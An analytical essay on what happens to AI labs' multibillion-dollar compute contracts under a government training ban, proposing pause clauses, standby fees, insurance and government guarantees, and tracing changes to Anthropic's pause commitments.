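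A developer can easily replace a single tenant that leaves during a shortage. In early 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, after disagreements over financing and changes in OpenAI's forecasts. Nvidia paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*. Hindustan Times later reported that Crusoe had leased the expansion to Microsoft instead. At the time, though, other large companies were still free to train models and wanted more capacity.

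A pause that bound every lab would put many more machines on the market, and the labs most likely to rent them for training could not do so. If all labs used 60% of their compute for training and experiments, serving would have to grow by 150% to use the freed compute. Customers are unlikely to want that much more AI right away at the old price. Providers would probably have to cut prices until new uses became worthwhile, and providers with large loan payments due might cut first.

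Demand for compute to serve users could still stop compute prices from collapsing. Hindustan Times reported in April that some top AI companies were reaching the limit of what they could offer users because they lacked compute. Cheaper compute would also let labs offer longer answers or more work by AI agents for the same price. A long ban might even support the value of existing chips if companies ordered fewer new ones. But demand could weaken as the ban went on if customers lost interest because no better models were coming.

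A temporary ban also makes it harder for the provider to rent the machines to someone else. If the lab is entitled to its machines back after twelve months, the provider can't promise them to another customer for three years. It might get a good hourly price from short-term customers, but the machines would probably be idle for part of the time.

### If the lab owes the money but cannot pay

The lab may lose its case and still be unable to pay. Under clause 11(c) of the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. CoreWeave could use that time to approach its lenders or look for other customers. It could terminate the agreement if OpenAI still had not paid undisputed fees after a notice and a cure period.

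Ordinary contract damages are meant to put the provider where it would have been if the lab had paid. Suppose the lab in the example stops paying after the first year, with $40 billion still to come. If the provider terminates and resells all the capacity at half price, it earns $20 billion over the remaining four years and loses the other $20 billion. If nobody wants the machines, it saves about $5.3 billion on electricity and loses about $34.7 billion. A court would reduce either loss figure somewhat because the provider would be getting the money early.

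The duty to mitigate normally prevents a party from recovering losses it could reasonably have avoided. Clause 10(d) of OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave sets a higher standard. If CoreWeave terminates for OpenAI's breach, CoreWeave must use best efforts to transfer or sell the servers to reduce what OpenAI owes, though it need not accept terms that are commercially unreasonable overall. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave is doing too little, the two companies' chief executives must work out an appropriate level of effort together.

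The clause has several weaknesses for a lab:

- It applies only after CoreWeave terminates. While the contract continues, OpenAI has exclusive use of its reserved capacity, and CoreWeave has no duty under this clause to find someone else for idle machines.
- CoreWeave can transfer or sell the servers only after a transition period, during which it generally keeps supplying OpenAI and OpenAI keeps paying.
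- The clause deducts revenue from "transfers or sales" of servers, but it mentions separately that CoreWeave may configure them for a new customer. CoreWeave could argue that rental income from the new customer does not reduce OpenAI's debt. OpenAI would have the better reply, because the resale duty exists to minimize its fees and renting the servers out is the obvious way to do that.

OpenAI might try to limit the redacted sum it owes after a termination for nonpayment by citing clause 8(b), which bars most claims for "lost revenues". CoreWeave would answer that clause 10(d) deals specifically with payment after termination, and courts usually prefer a specific clause to a general one.

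If the redacted term is a fixed sum or formula, a New York court would enforce it unless it was out of proportion to the likely loss. In *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd* (1977), the state's highest court upheld a clause that made a dairy pay half the remaining rent on its delivery trucks after it broke the lease. The same formula would give the provider in the example $20 billion.

The provider's landlord may have no duty to mitigate. In *Holy Properties v. Kenneth Cole Productions* (1995), the same court held that a commercial landlord could leave abandoned premises empty and still collect the rent. If both contracts followed these rules, the provider would have to find a new customer for the lab's servers, while its landlord could leave the building empty and demand the full rent.

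### What bankruptcy would change

A ban would not immediately make a well-funded lab insolvent. Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit were about twice its compute and infrastructure obligations for the year to September 2027. But its annual commitments extend well beyond that year, and a long ban might frighten off the customers and investors whose money it needs to meet them.

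A lab that could no longer pay might file for Chapter 11, the U.S. procedure for reorganizing a company under court supervision. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code would then let it, with the judge's approval, keep or reject contracts that both sides still had to perform. To keep a compute contract, it would have to make up missed payments and show that it could meet future ones. Rejecting the contract would count as a breach and give the provider a claim for damages.

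The provider's claim against the lab might be worth little. If the claim were for $20 billion and unsecured creditors received 30 cents on the dollar, the provider would collect $6 billion. A hell-or-high-water clause would not stop a bankrupt lab from rejecting an equipment lease. The lease company would get its chips back and have a claim for its loss, but it would also need to find another customer for the chips.

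Bankruptcy, unlike frustration of purpose, could also let the lab separate training from serving. A company in bankruptcy must keep or reject each contract as a whole, but it can treat separate contracts differently, so a lab could keep its serving contract and reject one for a training cluster. If both purchases were order forms under one master agreement, the provider would argue that they were a single contract, which the lab had to keep or reject as a whole.

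OpenAI's agreement lets CoreWeave terminate if OpenAI becomes the subject of a bankruptcy petition, but federal law generally makes such clauses unenforceable once the case begins. The filing also stops most attempts to collect earlier debts. CoreWeave would have to wait for OpenAI to decide whether to keep or reject the contract, although OpenAI would normally have to pay for compute it used in the meantime.

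If the provider also went bankrupt, its landlord could lose more than its other creditors. The Bankruptcy Code caps a landlord's claim for future rent at one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years, whichever is greater. For a building with ten years left at $2 billion a year, the landlord could claim about $3 billion plus any back rent, even though its bank may have lent against the full $20 billion. The cap applies to real estate leases, so it would probably not limit the provider's own claim against a lab for computing services.

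### Why the parties would probably renegotiate

A lab that could not pay in full could usually offer its provider an alternative to termination. Suppose the lab in the example can afford $7 billion of its $10 billion bill during the ban. If the provider terminates the contract and resells all the machines' capacity at half price, it gets $5 billion for the year and a doubtful claim for the rest. If it accepts the $7 billion and the lab releases the idle machines, the provider can resell their capacity at half price for $3 billion. The provider would then receive the full $10 billion, and the lab would keep the machines it needs to serve customers.

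Even at a quarter of the original price, reselling the capacity would bring the provider's income to $8.5 billion, enough to cover debt service, rent and electricity. The lab has exclusive use of the capacity and the provider controls subletting, so neither can resell the idle machines without the other's agreement. That gives both a reason to settle, as gas pipelines and producers did with most of their take-or-pay claims.

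The provider may need its lenders' permission to make such a deal. CoreWeave's loan restricts changes to the OpenAI contract that would harm the lenders. Other changes material to the lenders need consent from Morgan Stanley and MUFG, the banks that arranged the loan, as long as they still hold enough of it. The banks cannot unreasonably withhold consent. A bank might reasonably object to a permanent discount but accept a one-year reduction if the lab extended its contract.

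Lenders would have their own reasons to agree. If they seized the chips during an industry-wide ban, they would have to sell or rent them in a weak market, and the chips would lose value in the meantime. Agreement would be harder for a loan with many lenders, such as Project Jupiter's, because one bank might expect a short ban and want to wait, while another might want its money back immediately.

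## Which contract terms would make a pause affordable?

A lab and its provider could include a pause clause when they sign their contract. It would let the lab pay less for machines left idle by a training ban, while ensuring the provider could still pay its lenders and landlord. They could instead renegotiate after a ban began, but by then nervous lenders would have to agree and the bill would be growing daily. The invented lab, which owes $10 billion a year and uses 60% of its capacity for training and experiments, illustrates what a pause clause would cost.

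### When the clause would apply

The trigger should be a legal act that both sides can look up. The clause could apply whenever a statute, regulation, agency order or injunction forbids either company to train models above a stated size, or to supply compute for that training. Because it covers orders addressed to either company, the lab's bill would no longer differ by billions of dollars depending on which one the government restricted. The force majeure clause would still cover an order that shut the whole site.

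Quinn Emanuel advises data center companies to list government moratoriums by name and to specify whether relief extends to take-or-pay obligations. Some force majeure clauses require an event to prevent performance, while others require only that it hinder or delay it. A pause clause can avoid disputes over whether a pause meets that standard by making relief depend only on whether the order forbids the training. It should also make foreseeability irrelevant, since the parties foresaw a pause when they wrote the clause.

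If the clause defines a qualifying order too loosely, a lab could claim relief for a trivial order or for one that its own lawbreaking provoked. The parties could require the order to last at least 30 days, with relief then backdated to the first day, and could deny relief if the lab's breach of law or contract led to the order.

The clause also has to limit how much capacity the lab can release. A percentage fixed at signing would soon be wrong. For example, Tom's Hardware's upper estimate of the share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to serving models fell from 44% to 27% in a year. An outside auditor could instead measure the share of capacity the lab used for the forbidden work over the previous six months. The provider can't do this if, like CoreWeave, it has no right to look at its customer's data. A lab that expected a ban might relabel ordinary work as training, so the contract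 should also cap the share it can release, at 60% in the example.

### What the lab would pay during the ban

The lab pays a standby fee of $2.5 billion a year for the machines it releases, or about 42% of their normal price. It still pays $4 billion for the machines that serve its customers. The total of $6.5 billion matches the provider's debt service and rent, and the lab saves $3.5 billion over a twelve-month ban.

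That fee is slightly too low for the provider to break even. The serving machines use about $530 million of electricity a year, and the provider has staff to pay. A standby fee of about $3 billion would cover the electricity and reduce the lab's saving to just under $3 billion. The parties should fix the fee as a percentage of the price when they sign, because a provider that could recover its "actual costs" would have a reason to inflate them.

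A lab that finds customers for some of its idle machines can take them back at full price. If it converts a third of its training capacity to serving customers, its bill for the year rises from $6.5 billion to about $7.7 billion. The provider can charge according to whether a machine is switched on for the lab, without knowing what it is computing. The contract could set a minimum release period of 30 days to stop the lab from releasing machines every night and taking them back every morning.

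This pricing would leave some machines idle even though customers would have paid something to use them. Under an ordinary take-or-pay contract, the lab has already paid for its idle machines, so it will use them for any work that earns more than the cost of switching over. Under the pause clause, bringing back a machine costs another 58% of its normal price, so the work must cover that too. A reduced price for converted machines would help, as would the freedom to rent them to someone else.

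OpenAI needs CoreWeave's consent to sublet, so a ban could leave machines idle because the two companies disagreed about who could use them. A pause clause could let either company find a temporary customer. The provider might get the first chance, since otherwise the lab could offer the provider's own customers a lower price. The provider could also reject a customer that was a credit risk or planned to do the forbidden training. The lab could also assign the released part of the contract permanently, but should remain liable if the new customer doesn't pay.

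The parties must also divide the resale income, or the provider could collect twice for the same machine. If they resell all the idle capacity at half price, $2.2 billion remains after paying $800 million for the electricity those machines use. The provider could first use some of that to cover the electricity for the serving machines. If the companies then split the rest equally, each gets about $830 million, and the lab's total bill falls to roughly $5.7 billion.

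### What happens when the ban ends or drags on

A provider that accepts less money during a ban may want a longer contract in return. If the ban covers the second year, the contract for the released machines could run for an extra year after the fifth. A fair clause would set a lower price for that year in advance, because the chips would be old by then. At half price, the provider would earn $3 billion in the sixth year, or $2.2 billion after electricity. Discounted at 10% a year, that is worth about $1.5 billion at the time of the ban, a large part of the $3.5 billion it gave up. The extension is worth much less if the provider could otherwise rent the same chips to somebody else.

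A make-up right would do more for the lab, because it would turn the lab's $2.5 billion of standby fees into credit for later compute. Gas buyers have long bargained for this right, but it would cost a compute provider more than a gas seller, because the provider can't store unused hours. The lab could also save its credit for a shortage, when the provider could otherwise sell those hours at a higher price. The provider would reasonably limit the credit to spare capacity and have it expire after two years.

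After a long ban, the lab should be able to end the contract for the released machines. Suppose it can do so after twelve months by paying 80% of the remaining standby fees. If the ban began at the start of the second year, ending the contract would cost $6 billion at the end of that year, $4 billion a year later, and $2 billion a year after that. The provider would need another $500 million a year from resale to make up the difference. It could earn that, after paying for electricity, by reselling at about 22% of the original price.

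The fee is a third of the normal price for the remaining years. The oil company Tullow could have left its rig contract at any time for 60% of the daily rate, whereas the lab could leave only after a year of a ban it did not control. The clause could bar the lab from leaving if the order is due to expire within six months, so that it doesn't leave just before training resumes.

### The price of the clause

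The provider would want payment for accepting this risk. A simple estimate of the clause's yearly cost is:

chance of a pause each year × its length in years × (normal fees for idle capacity − standby fees)

Assuming a 5% chance each year of a twelve-month pause, that gives 0.05 × 1 × ($6 billion − $2.5 billion), or $175 million a year. The lab would pay 1.75% more for its compute, before any charge for risk. If each year's chance is independent, the chance of at least one pause during the contract is about 23%.

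The table changes one assumption at a time. It ignores resale, extensions and the right to terminate.

| Assumption changed | Lab's saving if the pause happens | Expected yearly cost | Share of contract price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5 billion | $175 million | 1.75% |
| Yearly chance is 1% | $3.5 billion | $35 million | 0.35% |
| Yearly chance is 20% | $3.5 billion | $700 million | 7% |
| Pause lasts three months | $875 million | $44 million | 0.44% |
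| Pause lasts two years | $7 billion | $350 million | 3.5% |
| Lab converts a third of its training capacity | $2.3 billion | $117 million | 1.17% |
| Standby fee also covers electricity for serving | $3 billion | $148 million | 1.48% |

The probability of a pause matters most, and nobody can measure it well. A provider that read about the proposed bans of late 2026 might insist on 20%, while a lab might argue for 1%. That disagreement could prevent a deal even if they agreed on the other terms. They could reduce the disagreement by letting the lab choose a higher standby fee, which makes the clause cheaper at any probability.

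The sums are much larger for a real lab. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals by stated amount would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. If the clause cost 1.75% of that, Anthropic would pay about $1.8 billion a year for it. The clause would save Anthropic about $36 billion in a twelve-month ban that affected it as it does the lab in the example.

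### Would lenders accept it?

Lenders prefer contracts under which the customer's payments cannot fall. Lawyers told Reuters in September 2026 that force majeure provisions were becoming more common in data center development agreements, and Reuters reported that this worried lenders and investors. A pause clause would add another circumstance in which they could be paid less than they expected.

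It could also breach the provider's loan terms. CoreWeave's loan against an OpenAI contract requires billing of at least 85% of the forecast. The example provider would bill 65% during the ban, so under the same test its parent would have to add $500 million of equity every quarter. The provider would also fail the separate debt service test of 1.40, since its $6.5 billion of income would not cover fixed costs and electricity. For the provider to pass the 85% test without new equity, the lab would have to pay a standby fee of $4.5 billion, and the clause would then save the lab only $1.5 billion.

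The loan therefore also needs a pause clause that measures the provider against its expected standby income while the ban lasts. Quinn Emanuel recommends comparing the relief provisions in a project's leases, loans, guarantees and customer contracts before anyone signs. Without that comparison, a provider could default on its loan because of a discount it gave its customer.

Lenders might charge the provider more interest because of the clause. CoreWeave, a similar company, said in its annual report that it cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points in 2025, a saving it valued at roughly $700 million a year. If the example provider owed $20 billion and its lenders demanded an extra half a percentage point, the clause would cost another $100 million a year.

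Even so, lenders have a reason to accept the clause, because they do not share in the provider's profit. Suppose that under an ordinary contract there is an 80% chance that the lab pays the full $10 billion during a ban, and a 20% chance that a court, Congress or the lab's lack of money cuts this to $4 billion. The provider's expected income is then $8.8 billion, more than the $6.5 billion it would receive under the clause. But its lenders and landlord are owed only $6.5 billion, so they gain nothing from the extra income and lose if the payment falls to $4 billion. They should prefer a dependable $6.5 billion, provided the lab can afford it.

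A lender that trusts New York courts to enforce take-or-pay promises, and trusts the lab to stay solvent, would reject the 20% estimate and refuse the clause. It might be right about the courts, given how they have treated such promises, but the lab's solvency is harder to predict several years ahead. Still, contracts are changing quickly enough to make new terms possible. A Quinn Emanuel partner told Reuters that a data center contract signed in September looked "massively different" from one signed in January.

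### Would the provider report less backlog?

Providers use their backlog of contracted revenue to persuade investors that their data centers will have customers when they open. In the same annual report, CoreWeave said that its average contract had lengthened from four years to five and that its largest customer's share of the backlog had fallen from 85% to no more than 35%. Providers would not welcome a term that made this revenue look uncertain.

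US accounting rules generally let a seller count only the revenue that a customer has committed to pay. If the customer can leave at any time without a substantial penalty, revenue from later years usually doesn't count. A pause clause should reduce the seller's reported figure less than such an exit right would, because the lab can't invoke it at will. While a ban remained unlikely, an auditor might not require any reduction, depending on the clause's exact wording.

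The provider in the example would deduct $17.5 billion from a $50 billion contract if it had to assume a ban in every year, but $875 million if it deducted only the expected cost. It would collect the same cash either way, and it could report the full contract value alongside the amount that a ban might suspend. Investors might still prefer a competitor with a larger headline figure, so a provider would find it easier to offer the clause if its rivals did too.

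### Could a lab use a ban to escape a bad deal?

If compute prices fell by half, the lab would be paying $6 billion a year for training capacity it could rent elsewhere for $3 billion. The lab might then welcome a ban, or even lobby for one.

The standby fee makes this a poor plan for a short ban, because the lab would pay $2.5 billion for machines it couldn't use, lose a year of training, and then return to the old price. The right to leave after twelve months is more dangerous. A lab that left at the end of the second year would have paid $8.5 billion in standby and termination fees. If the ban then ended, the lab could rent replacement machines for the remaining three years for $9 billion. Its total of $17.5 billion would be $6.5 billion less than the $24 billion it would have paid under the old contract.

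The provider could protect itself with a right of first refusal. If the lab resumed frontier training within, say, a year of leaving, it would have to buy compute from the old provider first, at the old price, with its termination fee credited toward the purchase. The contract could also deny relief to a lab that privately asked an agency for an order against itself, but not to one that publicly supported a general law.

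A lab could hardly plan on this, because it would need a government to pass a ban that lasted at least a year and then lift it at a convenient time. A year without training could also cost the lab more than $6.5 billion if competitors abroad kept going. The risk is greater with a lab that has already fallen behind and would be glad to see everyone stop.

### Who could carry a loss that strikes every provider at once?

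A fire insurer can pay for one burned warehouse from the premiums of thousands that didn't burn, but a general training ban would hit every compute contract in the same month. If ten providers each gave one lab the example's clause and pooled the $175 million a year each charged for it, the pool would collect $1.75 billion a year. A twelve-month ban would cost the pool $35 billion, or twenty years of premiums.

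One alternative is for another company to promise in advance to take the idle machines. Nvidia has made a similar promise to CoreWeave, in which it owns shares. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025), Nvidia must buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use. The research firm Sacra, in *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*, notes that CoreWeave must first sell what it can to other customers. Sacra argues that the arrangement makes CoreWeave's expansion easier to finance, because Nvidia has to pay for machines that would otherwise earn nothing.

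Nvidia's promise would be less useful in a training ban than its price suggests:

- It covers unsold capacity. Machines that a lab is holding on standby are arguably sold, so the lab would have to release them completely before CoreWeave could offer them to Nvidia.
- Nvidia's duty depends on CoreWeave meeting standards for delivery and service availability, according to the business news site Verdict. If a government stopped CoreWeave from supplying compute, Nvidia would probably owe nothing.
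- Spread evenly to April 2032, $6.3 billion is about $950 million a year. The idle capacity in the single invented contract normally costs $6 billion a year.
- A long ban could also reduce Nvidia's chip sales, so its help would be due when its own business was weakest.

A better backstop would come from a company that a ban wouldn't hurt. A drug company, or a large cloud firm with plenty of other customers, could charge an annual fee for promising to rent a set number of machines at a low price if a ban occurred. This arrangement is more natural than pure insurance because the company would get cheap compute when it paid out. But few such companies could use tens of thousands of linked chips at short notice.

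Insurers could sell cover too. Quinn Emanuel advises developers to coordinate their builder's-risk, delay-in-startup and political-risk policies with their force majeure clauses, so that an event that excuses a party doesn't also void its insurance. Those policies are a poor fit for a training ban, because the first two kinds generally deal with construction and political-risk cover usually concerns foreign governments. An insurer would have to write a new policy, perhaps one that paid a fixed sum when a named kind of law took effect. If the policy used the same trigger as the contract, the provider would not risk losing its fees to a pause that the policy didn't cover.

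The premium would be well above the expected loss. Since all claims would arrive at once, the insurer would need to hold nearly the full $3.5 billion for each contract like the example. If its investors wanted a return six percentage points higher than that money earned in safe bonds, this would add $210 million a year to the $175 million expected loss. The total of $385 million is about 3.9% of the contract price. A lab rich enough to hold the reserve itself could avoid the insurer's overheads, but it would tie up its own money in much the same way.

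A government can carry losses that no private pool could. When private insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law under which the federal government shares large insured losses from terrorism. The federal government could likewise guarantee part of the standby fee during a ban it ordered. If the Treasury paid half, it would owe $1.25 billion on the example contract for a twelve-month ban. Unlike compensation voted afterwards, a guarantee would let lenders know before lending how much the government would pay.

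Taxpayers could object that they were protecting some of the world's most valuable companies from a safety rule. The cost might also discourage officials from ordering a pause they believed was necessary. Charging labs and providers an annual fee for the guarantee would partly answer the taxpayers' objection, but officials might still be discouraged because the whole bill would come due when they had to decide.

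### Should a voluntary safety pause count?

Labs sometimes pause without a government order. Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). From a safety standpoint, a lab that finds something alarming should be able to stop that day, without waiting for Congress or weighing the cost of idle machines.

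But a provider can't give a large discount for an event its customer controls. A lab with disappointing sales could announce a safety pause and cut its bill by 35%. The provider would have to argue in court that the lab's fears were insincere, and judges are poorly qualified to decide whether a model is dangerous.

A provider would more readily accept a smaller discount with a time limit. Suppose the lab can pause voluntarily for up to six weeks a year and pays 75% of the normal price for idle machines during the pause. Six weeks of idle training capacity normally costs about $690 million, so a full six-week pause would save the lab $173 million. If the lab took such a pause in one year out of five, the provider's expected cost would be about $35 million a year, or 0.35% of the contract price. An outside evaluator could confirm that training had stopped, which is much easier than judging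 the lab's reasons.

The provider could also offer a delay without a discount. The lab would pay the full fee during a voluntary pause and receive the unused hours later, when the provider had machines free. The lab would have little reason to invent a safety concern, since its total bill would stay the same. This would not help a lab that was short of cash, so the parties should reserve the $2.5 billion standby fee for government bans.

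### Anthropic's promise to plan its finances for a pause

Anthropic once promised the kind of preparation that a pause clause would provide. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" (Anthropic, 2023), and to do the same for a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, it would work on security and other safeguards while its partners kept access to existing models.

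That plan resembles the example, in which training stops and serving continues. But the promise did not specify how long a pause Anthropic should be able to afford, how much cash it should hold, or what terms it should seek from compute providers. A company could claim to have kept such a promise by holding plenty of cash, signing flexible contracts, or earning enough from customers to pay for idle machines.

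Anthropic dropped the financial pledge from the governance commitments in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy still required the company to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place. Anthropic instead undertook to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses and to rehearse them. It kept the same wording on pauses in May 2025. Rehearsals are useful, but they don't reduce what a provider can bill after a pause.

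The February 2026 rewrite went further and removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. For highly capable models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead promises to delay development as needed if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

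Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported a similar explanation from an executive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that the old policy gave people the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if others did not. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance organization, describes the new version as the policy's most significant update so far.

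An April 2026 revision softened the change slightly. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the listed situations. It contained no promise to arrange the company's finances for a pause, though it did require a designated officer to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Its only example of a major contract was a partnership to deploy models, but a ten-year compute minimum would seem to qualify too, and the officer could ask what Anthropic would owe if training stopped.

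The answer has become more important since 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that growing more slowly than it expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same document that the company will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. If that is right, Anthropic is most likely to pause for a long time when a government or an industry agreement also stops its rivals. Its providers would then have the most trouble finding other customers.

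A lab could make the 2023 promise measurable by publishing how much it would owe under its compute contracts during a twelve-month training ban and how many months it could keep paying. The lab in the example would report $10 billion under its present terms and $6.5 billion with the pause clause.
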